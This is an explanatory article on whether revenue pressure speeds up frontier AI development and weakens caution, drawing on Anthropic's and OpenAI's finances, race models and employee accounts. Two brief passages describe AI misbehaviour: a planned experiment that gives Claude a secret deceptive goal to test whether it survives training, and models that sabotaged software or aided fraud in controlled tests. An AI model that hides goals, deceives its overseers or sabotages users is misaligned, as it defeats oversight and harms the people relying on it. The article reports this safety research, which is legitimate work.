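# Revenue targets and the pace of frontier AI development

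## How AI companies count revenue and set targets

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else, while Google and Meta build theirs inside much larger businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have told investors to expect very fast sales growth, and both have signed contracts for computing capacity that they can pay for only if that growth happens. Observers disagree about whether this pressure makes the models improve faster and the companies less careful.

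### Where the money comes from

Individuals tend to pay for a model through a fixed monthly subscription. Businesses and software developers mostly pay by use, measured in tokens, the small units of text or code that the model reads and writes, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes. Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, with about $3.8 billion from charges by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI also sells advertising inside ChatGPT, a business it began in 2026 and now puts at $3 billion a year, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports.

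Some of these sales pass through cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity over the internet. Amazon and Google resell Claude to their own business customers and collect the payments. Reuters found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales were made this way and that the two providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

The largest cost is compute, the computing capacity a company uses to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A year earlier, the same costs were 201% of revenue.

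Part of that compute goes to the capabilities team, the researchers and engineers who work to make the company's models able to do more. They try out training methods on small models, prepare data and practice tasks, carry out the large training runs and test the resulting models. The team doesn't sell anything, so a sales plan can affect its work only indirectly, through the projects managers choose, the share of compute they give the team and when they want a model ready.

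### Recognised revenue and run rate

Recognised revenue is money that a company has earned in a past period and counted under accounting rules. In the United States, these rules are called generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. If a customer pays $240 in January for a year of access, the company recognises $20 each month, because it earns the money as it provides the service.

A run rate, also called annualised revenue, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Companies choose the period, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that it can be a quarter, a month or a single day. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two. Willison (2026) quoted that formula in May from a Reuters column that relied on an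 unnamed source, and Ehsan (2026) gives the same formula in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, an account of Anthropic's November share filing.

The two measures can differ by billions of dollars for the same company at the same time. Anthropic told investors that its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Four such quarters make $67 billion. Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis, working from the same results, put annualised revenue at about $74 billion, as Business Standard reported. The difference comes from growth within the quarter. Multiplying the quarter by four gives the average pace of July, August and September, which for a steadily growing company is roughly its pace in the middle of August. A run rate at the end of September gives the pace of September alone. Growth of about 10.5% a month would produce both numbers:

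| Month | Revenue ($bn) | Scaled up to a year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| July | 5.05 | 60.6 |
| August | 5.58 | 67.0 |
| September | 6.17 | 74.0 |
| Whole quarter | 16.80 | 67.2 |

The monthly figures here are only an illustration, and SemiAnalysis's figure is probably a little high. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter*, and about $71 billion on 30 September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. NDTV Profit attributes the $71 billion to the company, while Ehsan presents it as a calculation. The increase over those two months is about 4.5% a month, which implies revenue of roughly $17.0 billion for July through September. Anthropic's final figure for the quarter, in an amended filing of 2 November, was $16.96 billion, as Financial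 Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports. The run rate and the accounts therefore agree quite well after allowing for growth.

Growth slowed over the summer, which the quarterly totals alone would not have shown. Revenue rose by about 45% from the second quarter to the third. Spread evenly, that is about 13% a month and would put September's run rate near $76 billion, which is too high. In October the run rate then jumped by about 14%, to $81 billion.

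According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns that its run-rate revenue does not replace GAAP revenue, is not a forecast, has not been independently checked and can fluctuate with holidays. It can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. The company expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply.

### Two figures for OpenAI

OpenAI was still a private company at the end of 2026, and much of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from leaks. In late September, Axios and other outlets reported annualised revenue of about $70 billion. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times put the figure at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a November interview that the company had ended the third quarter close to $50 billion, so the higher figure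 must have measured something else, and the gap doesn't show that revenue fell.

Axios itself explained the $70 billion figure in October. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) reports that the figure came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. The two companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with GAAP, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. To reach $70 billion, OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue to match Anthropic's method.

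This explains the direction of the gap better than its size. Amazon and Google kept about $351 million of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or less than 8%, so counting Anthropic's sales OpenAI's way would lower them only a little. But counting OpenAI's sales Anthropic's way raised them by 40%. Either OpenAI's partners keep a far larger share of what they sell, or the $70 billion included something more. Mills gives no breakdown that would show which. By Anthropic's method, the two companies were about level at the end of September, with Anthropic at $71 billion and OpenAI at $70 billion, but by each company's own method Anthropic led by some $20 billion.

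The length of OpenAI's measuring period is also unknown. Its metric combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use, and the company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. The period matters because sales surged after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, and a few weeks of high sales raise a run rate based on one month much more than one based on a quarter.

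$70 billion was also a projection. In early October OpenAI showed investors a forecast of at least that much annualised revenue by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). Infobae estimates that this required 40% growth in three months, which assumes that the forecast used OpenAI's own, lower count. On the grossed-up count, OpenAI would already have reached $70 billion. The Wall Street Journal's source said that November's figure was nearly 20% below the internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. It is not public whether that outlook and the $70 billion forecast refer to the same date or use the same method.

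Even the growth claims do not quite match. The Wall Street Journal's account of Friar's interview said that growth in the enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter, while OpenAI told Fortune, Forlini's magazine, that the enterprise run rate had doubled. These are different claims, and a reader of only one article would not notice the discrepancy. Leaked run rates are therefore usable as evidence of a trend only if the same company calculated them the same way on both dates. The flat run rate from September to November meets that condition reasonably well, since Friar's statement supports the September figure.

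### Who sets the target, and who sees it

A revenue target is the revenue a company sets in its own plan for a month, quarter or year. Press reports often conflate targets with investors' expectations, which can differ. Someone who attended Anthropic's presentation to investors told Reuters that the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard. A month or so earlier, investors had been forecasting $120 billion, a SemiAnalysis analyst said in a report carried by The Irish Times, so a company could meet the lower number and still disappoint its shareholders.

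Compute commitments make a missed target more serious because they keep much of a company's costs from falling along with sales. These are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the company uses it, and companies sign many of them before they know what demand will be. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. That is almost exactly Anthropic's run rate at the start of that period, so if sales did not grow, the payments would take up nearly all of them. Cash the company has already raised would help cover its costs for a while.

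How a shortfall hurts a company depends on who owns it. A public company must publish its accounts every quarter, and shareholders can sell within minutes of reading them. Anthropic became a public company only in November 2026, when it listed on Nasdaq. It stated on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that there had been no public market for its ordinary shares. It also described itself as a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic had to start updating its accounts slightly before the listing. Under US securities rules, its June accounts would have gone stale on 13 November, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains, so it needed to add the September quarter to proceed with the offering after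 that date.

Managers of a private company set internal targets and choose how much of them to show investors. OpenAI was private throughout 2026 and plans to list in 2027. A private company has no public quarterly report to reveal a missed target, but a leak can reveal some of the same information. When news broke in December that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter targets, shares in SoftBank, one of its large investors, fell 7% in Tokyo, according to Infobae.

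The people who build frontier models at Google or Meta work in a division of a public company that reports quarterly and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Top management sets the division's target, and outsiders rarely see it. Strong advertising revenue can hide a poor quarter for AI products in the company's results. Even when a company publishes a division's revenue, it may not say how much came from AI. Ehsan notes that Amazon reported $45.98 billion in third-quarter revenue for its cloud business without disclosing how much of it came from Anthropic.

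Until November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to report to public shareholders every quarter. Any commercial pressure that shaped their earlier models came from private investors, internal plans, contracts and rivals. Anyone who blames quarterly reporting for the pace of AI therefore has to point to Google, Meta and other listed companies, or to the period since Anthropic's listing.

### Research, training and release

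"Faster AI development" can mean faster research, training, release, or progress at the frontier, and revenue pressure may not affect them all equally. Research is the search for better methods, mostly through experiments on smaller models. Training applies those methods at full scale and ties up large amounts of compute. Release makes a finished model available to customers. The pace of the frontier is how fast the best models' measured capabilities improve. Better research and larger training runs can raise that pace, but more frequent releases don't necessarily do so.

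On 9 November, for example, the day before it filed the price range for its share sale, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Observer, these are two variants of one underlying model, and their selling points were lower cost and higher speed. We can infer little from the two new products about whether the most capable model in the world had improved. Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models". Making an existing level of capability cheaper is compatible with that call, while a larger training run would be harder to reconcile with it.

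Training can also slow down while sales grow. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was struggling to keep up with demand for Claude. Research is harder to observe from outside. The company says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express, but that figure does not measure how many useful ideas the work produced. thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If that reading is right, shareholders have invested partly in the speed of Anthropic's research.

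People hold three competing views about how revenue affects frontier AI development. The first is that revenue pressure speeds up development and makes companies less cautious. The second is that commercial success pays for safety work and gives careful companies influence over the others. The third is that revenue is not the main driver of progress, and may even draw people and compute away from frontier research. These views differ on four questions: whether revenue targets change which capabilities teams work on; whether more revenue makes frontier models improve faster; whether companies keep their safety commitments (public promises to test, restrict, delay or stop a model under stated conditions) when doing so costs them revenue; and whether ownership, reporting rules or agreements between companies can reduce revenue pressure.

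## The case that revenue pressure speeds up development and weakens caution

People who think revenue pressure makes AI companies faster and less careful argue that customers move to the best model available, so a company's revenue depends on releasing better models often. The company owes large sums for compute whether or not that revenue arrives, which makes a shortfall dangerous. Managers who fear a shortfall, they argue, therefore favour speed over safety work that would delay a release. Anthropic's share prospectus provides good evidence that new models bring in revenue and that a shortfall would hurt the company. The evidence that companies become less cautious as a result is weaker, and critics often rely on a mathematical model of a race and the testimony of former employees.

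### New models and revenue

In a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic wrote that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. "Overlapping" suggests that work on one model begins before the previous one is out. A company on that schedule has no natural pause to study a finished model at length before starting the next.

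An AI company's customers can leave quickly, at least in principle. Lasn, a software developer who uses Claude every day, argues in *Anthropic Has No Moat* that a customer can swap one model for another in an afternoon, because the customer's software, instructions and data stay on its own computers. That is probably truest for developers who call a model from their own code. A bank that has trained thousands of employees on one product would need longer.

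Some customers do switch that fast. Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different models, processed 13% of its text with open models, which anyone can download and modify, in April and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Yet Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Vercel's customers seem to have moved bulk work to cheap models while continuing to pay well for a better one. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so a company that stopped improving its models could not charge extra for long.

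Anthropic's existing customers, however, have mostly been spending more. According to The Indian Express, a group that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after accounting for customers who cut back or left. Few important customers can have left. The rest may have stayed and spent more because the models improved or simply because they found more uses for AI, and this figure doesn't show which.

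More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old, according to both TechCentral.ie and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Neither outlet names the quarter. It could be the second or third of 2026, because Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, gives full accounts only to June but some figures, such as customer counts, to 30 September.

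Whichever quarter the 80% figure covers, it doesn't measure how much revenue Anthropic would have lost by delaying those models, because many customers would have stayed on older ones. Suppose customers spend $100 in a quarter, $80 of it on new models. If those models had come out three months late and buyers had spent $65 of the $80 on their predecessors, the delay would have cost $15. Frequent releases also produce a high share almost automatically. If a company replaced its main model every three months and moved every customer to the new version, all its revenue would come from models under six months old, even if customers hardly noticed the difference. However, a delay could also lose revenue that the 80% leaves out, because customers who switch to a rival stop spending on older models too.

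A better test is how sales change when a company's models fall behind. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, from about 145% in the quarter before, and thezvi links the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic's growth picked up in October, after it released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's sales surged when it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled through November after GPT-6.2 disappointed users.

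These swings fit the claim that customers follow quality, but other things changed at the same time. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, according to TechCentral.ie, and thezvi mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Astra didn't reach customers until September, too late to explain a weak July. Anthropic still grew by 45% in its poor quarter. Being a few months behind the leader seems to slow a company's growth without reversing it, at least while the whole market is expanding this fast.

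### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic expects usage-based charges to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that many customers have no long-term contract and could reduce their spending at any time.

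Anthropic has much less freedom to reduce its own spending. The Indian Express reported that about 80% of the commitments in its draft prospectus were non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. However, Anthropic can end its lease of computing power from SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, while its contract with Amazon runs until 2036.

When a company's compute bill is fixed, a fall in sales can turn a profit into a loss. For example, a company that earns $100 million and spends $60 million on compute and $30 million on everything else makes a profit of $10 million. If sales fall by 20% and the compute bill stays the same, the company loses $10 million. If the compute bill fell in proportion, to $48 million, the company would still make $2 million.

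Anthropic's results show how quickly a company can go from profit to loss even when sales are rising. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and made an operating profit of $974 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). In the third quarter, revenue grew by 46% but compute costs grew by 77%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Blick's *Anthropic prépare son entrée en bourse avec 132 milliards*. At those growth rates, each dollar spent on compute brought in about $1.72 of revenue.

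In February 2026, Amodei discussed a hypothetical purchase with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which a company expects its revenue to reach $1 trillion a year and buys compute to match. If his revenue were $800 billion instead, he said in a remark quoted by Business Today, "there's no force on earth, no hedge on earth" that could stop him from going bankrupt. (A hedge is a financial arrangement that protects against a loss.) Anthropic's actual payments for the coming year are less than a tenth as large as that hypothetical purchase.

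Amodei was explaining why Anthropic had not bought more compute. Fear of a revenue shortfall can therefore make a company hold back before it signs a contract. That fear pushes the company to move faster mainly after it has signed and must find the revenue to pay.

Anthropic is not close to that point. It had $131.8 billion in reserves at the end of September, according to Blick, and *L'IPO d'Anthropic* (Souissi, 2026) reports that its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Together these would cover about three years of payments at the coming year's level, even with no revenue. The risk is further ahead, because most of its compute commitments fall due later.

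Some investors add pressure by making part of their money conditional. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion depends on conditions that the announcement did not list. Anthropic's backers have also promised more than they have paid. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $20 billion more in the company, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. These are upper limits, so Anthropic can't count on receiving the full amounts.

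Such terms give managers a reason to hurry if payment depends on sales or on listing by a certain date, but not if it depends on a regulator's approval.

Shareholders' expectations create similar pressure, though without a contract. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May made sense only if the company earned between $345 billion and $450 billion in 2030, which is four to six times its run rate in October. By the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, so its new shareholders either expected even more growth or were more confident of the same growth.

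### From a shortfall to less caution

Managers who expect a revenue shortfall can raise prices, hire salespeople, cut costs outside safety or look for new investors. The pressure weakens caution only if they choose to release models sooner or spend less on safety.

The cost of waiting gives AI companies a reason to shorten testing. At a run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic takes in about $1.6 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, each extra week of testing costs roughly $160 million in sales. Managers can estimate that loss more confidently than they can price the benefit of the extra week, which is a smaller chance of some harm that may never happen. The 10% is an assumption, but even a much smaller increase would make delay expensive for a company of this size.

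Revenue pressure can also affect how a company divides its resources, long before a release date. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. In a sample week in July, 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety, according to The Indian Express. Revenue pressure might have kept that share low, but data from a single week can't show whether the share had fallen or what the company would have chosen with less competition.

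Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't use them, Yeni Şafak reports. Companies write this part of a prospectus defensively because shareholders can sue over omitted risks. Still, Anthropic plainly sees a conflict between safety and speed. It tells investors that caution may slow its progress and does not promise to prevent this.

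Anthropic's conduct has also been mixed. Its decision to delay training a powerful model over security concerns is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument, in which revenue always outweighs caution. Yet thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too, and that the one step it will take alone is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic could hold this position and still sincerely want to go slower.

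### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman explain how this can happen in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* or causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

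Unlike a single careful developer, the teams also mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and value only winning. The leader has a capability of 0.7 and its rival 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.1 (0.7 minus 0.6). The rival can beat that by choosing a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.2 and a 30% chance of success. It accepts those odds because losing is worth nothing to it.

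The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which equals its lead. Its score is then 0.5, and the rival could match that only by taking no precautions at all. That would make disaster certain, so the rival has nothing to gain and the cutting stops.

The same reasoning works for other values of *e*. If the leader's safety is *s* and its lead is *d*, the rival must set its own safety just below *s* − *d* to win, and winning is then worth roughly *s* − *d* to it. Accepting defeat has an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*. The two are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

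| Leader's lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the leader's safety in both cases. If the chance of disaster was already very high, it rises proportionally less. With an enmity of 1, for example, it goes from 80% to 90%.

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and the teams know one another's capabilities and care only about winning, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the figures are 50% and 80%. The percentages follow from these assumptions, so only the direction of the effects, not their size, applies to real technologies.

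Revenue doesn't appear in the model, but critics of commercial pressure can add it through *e*. A company that needs sales to pay for its compute has more to lose when a rival releases a better AI model first. Leads in the industry are also small, and small leads are the dangerous ones in the model. TechCentral.ie observes that no paid AI model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long.

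### Objections to the race model

AI markets have several winners. Anthropic and OpenAI both have annual sales in the tens of billions of dollars, and coming second in one round of releases has not ruined either of them. This lowers *e*, which in the race model is the share of success's value that a developer loses by coming second. If the runner-up still gets 60% of that value, *e* is 0.4, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.5, compared with 0.2 if the runner-up gets nothing. The objection therefore weakens the model's finding that competition reduces safety, but does not overturn it.

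The market currently has room for several companies, but that weakens the result less if managers expect one company to pull away, because their expectations matter more here than current conditions. If thezvi's reading of the prospectus is right and Anthropic expects to lose unless its AI systems improve their successors, it has a reason to treat each round as if it might decide everything.

An accident would also cost the winner money. Business Today lists litigation, regulatory intervention, reputational damage and restrictions on deployment among the possible results of a serious safety failure. Most of the commercial damage from an ordinary accident falls on the company responsible. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is unrealistic for such accidents because it assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, and that a team concerned only with winning considers a disaster no worse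 than coming second.

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with a different structure. Developers who follow safety procedures spend more and move more slowly, while those who ignore them move faster but bear the risk of an accident themselves. Commercial self-interest can then favour caution, if an accident is likely and expensive enough. This objection to the case is strong for failures such as a data leak, where the company can expect to pay for much of the harm, but weak for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has, however much harm it does to others.

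A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, also narrows Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is enough to decide the winner. Otherwise, teams may learn that they are far apart and compete less. Published test scores and revenue figures could therefore ease or intensify a race, depending on how close the companies are and how much a small lead matters.

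*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers conclude that early habits, the opponent's choices, fear of falling behind and a general willingness to take risks all contributed to unsafe development.

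This supports the idea that competition can make people less careful even when they bear the risk themselves. But the participants were playing a game, not running a company. The researchers also varied only the maximum risk and did not compare a more competitive race with a less competitive one, so their recommendation to reduce competitive pressure depends on their interpretation and a mathematical model.

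*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, is in the racer's own interest. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing raises risks for the racer too, and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a manager who hurries in response to a rival may be making a mistake. But people under pressure do make mistakes, and the paper itself assumes that racing involves giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. Its argument is therefore stronger as a reason not to race than as evidence that companies won't.

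### What departing employees could see

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In public posts, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Leike was in a good position to know this because, as a team leader, he could see what his researchers asked for and received, and he had argued with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He was less able to tell why they made their decisions. The compute his team did not get might have served paying customers, or it might have gone into research on a more capable model that the leaders wanted for its own sake. His complaint about "products" suggests a commercial motive, but that is his interpretation of other people's decisions.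 His account also predates most of the sales growth and compute contracts that now create the revenue pressure.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he wrote that they were "gambling with our lives" and that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. As a researcher at Anthropic, he could observe its safety practices and hear what colleagues feared, so his evidence about Anthropic deserves more weight than his evidence about OpenAI. The criticisms in the report concern danger and speed, and they don't include an example of a revenue target changing a decision.

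People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, since satisfied staff have little reason to speak out. But many who stay own shares that gain value as the company grows, so their silence is weak evidence too.

Amodei responded to Coxon by calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and on the day of Anthropic's listing he described the pull between safety and progress as one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". The Associated Press also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That supports Coxon's worry about speed, but the report attributes the increase largely to help from AI, which a company would probably want even without a revenue target.

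## The case that commercial success pays for safety and influence

Anthropic's founders share many of the critics' worries about racing. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the company's strategy, they warned that rapid progress could set off competitive races and lead companies or governments to deploy untrustworthy systems. They concluded that a careful company should build powerful AI itself. The full argument, which took shape over several years, is that powerful AI is probably coming no matter who builds it, and researchers can make it safe only by working on the most capable models. Those models cost so much that only a company with customers and investors can build them. If that company succeeds, it can also persuade rivals and governments to be more careful.

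Anthropic makes the first two of these claims openly in its 2023 essay. It wrote that progress would "probably continue", so it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". The essay doesn't argue that sales should pay for safety research; the commercial part of the argument came later. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. The company also said "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House accord on AI.

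### If powerful AI is coming anyway

The argument assumes that someone will build powerful AI anyway, which is easy to believe because several rich companies are trying. Unless a new competitor's safety work is worth more than the time lost, the argument also assumes that the competitor won't make powerful AI arrive sooner, which is harder to show. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, writing that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology in the name of safety.

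Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began releasing its model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint did not stop other companies, but it was then a small newcomer, and rivals might react differently if a market leader held back.

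Anthropic has since become a leader. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's executives gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. A company can reasonably say that others set the pace if it stays slightly behind them, but much less so if its newest model is the one rivals have to beat.

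In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay doesn't cover incentives. He argues that the founders, investors and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, so a promise to resist it needs a detailed justification. The essay does mention the trade-off between caution and staying near the frontier, but it treats this as a judgement for the company to make and doesn't discuss who would profit from a wrong one.

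### Why safety researchers want frontier models

Anthropic's technical reasons are more convincing. Some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how behaviour changes as models get larger. Much of this work requires retraining a model and examining its internal workings, which ordinary customer access doesn't allow.

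Some safety experiments require training a model, which a customer who can only send Claude questions can't do. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes one planned by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. He planned to give a version of Claude a public goal, such as answering questions helpfully, and a secret one, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model towards answers people rate highly, and check whether the deception survived.

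Outside researchers have more options than they did in 2023. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a university with enough compute can download a fairly recent model and retrain it to deceive. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have. Researchers therefore no longer have to work for a frontier company to study many kinds of failure. Such a company still has an advantage in studying dangers that first appear in its newest model, and only its own staff can build a remedy into the product.

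Building frontier models takes a lot of money, and customers have covered most of Anthropic's costs. In 2023 the company noted that training a frontier system still cost far less than a project such as the Hubble Space Telescope. By 2026 it was spending almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in six months. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion, according to figures quoted by thezvi, so it had used only about $9.4 billion of investors' money since its founding. It earned almost $21 billion in revenue in the last 18 months of that period alone.

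This is good evidence that revenue can pay for frontier models, though it doesn't rule out other sources of funding. Taxpayers paid for the Hubble Space Telescope, for example. But a public AI programme would need legislators to approve several billion dollars every few months, which may be why Anthropic's founders chose to start a company.

### What customers will pay for

If Amodei's claim about business customers is correct, it would remove much of the conflict between safety and sales. Customers do pay extra for Claude. Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of spending on Vercel's platform in July 2026 but accounted for only 30% of the text, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. That works out at more than four times the average price of the other models there.

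The figures don't show why customers pay more. A software company might choose Claude because it is easier to control or because it writes better code. Whatever their reason, customers will only pay so much. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic's most capable model was having trouble attracting users that summer.

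Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. If a model sabotages a bank's software, the bank bears the loss, so it will pay for a model less likely to do that. If the model helps one of the bank's customers defraud a stranger, it does exactly what that customer wants, and most of the loss falls on the stranger. Anthropic's researchers have seen models do both in controlled tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

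An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Biology filters, for example, block requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they also block some harmless questions from scientists. The scientists get a slightly worse product, while almost none of the people protected from an attack are customers.

Suppose a filter costs a company $50 million a year in lost sales and reduces the expected damage from attacks by $500 million. The filter is well worth having. But if the company's customers would suffer only 1% of that damage, the protection is worth just $5 million to them, and they won't pay enough to cover the lost sales.

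Anthropic filters biology requests aggressively. In an exchange with Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's proposals for regulation, Amodei listed this filtering among the company's costly choices, along with delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi, who recounts the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A company may also fear lawsuits or new laws, which make it bear part of the cost of harm to outsiders.

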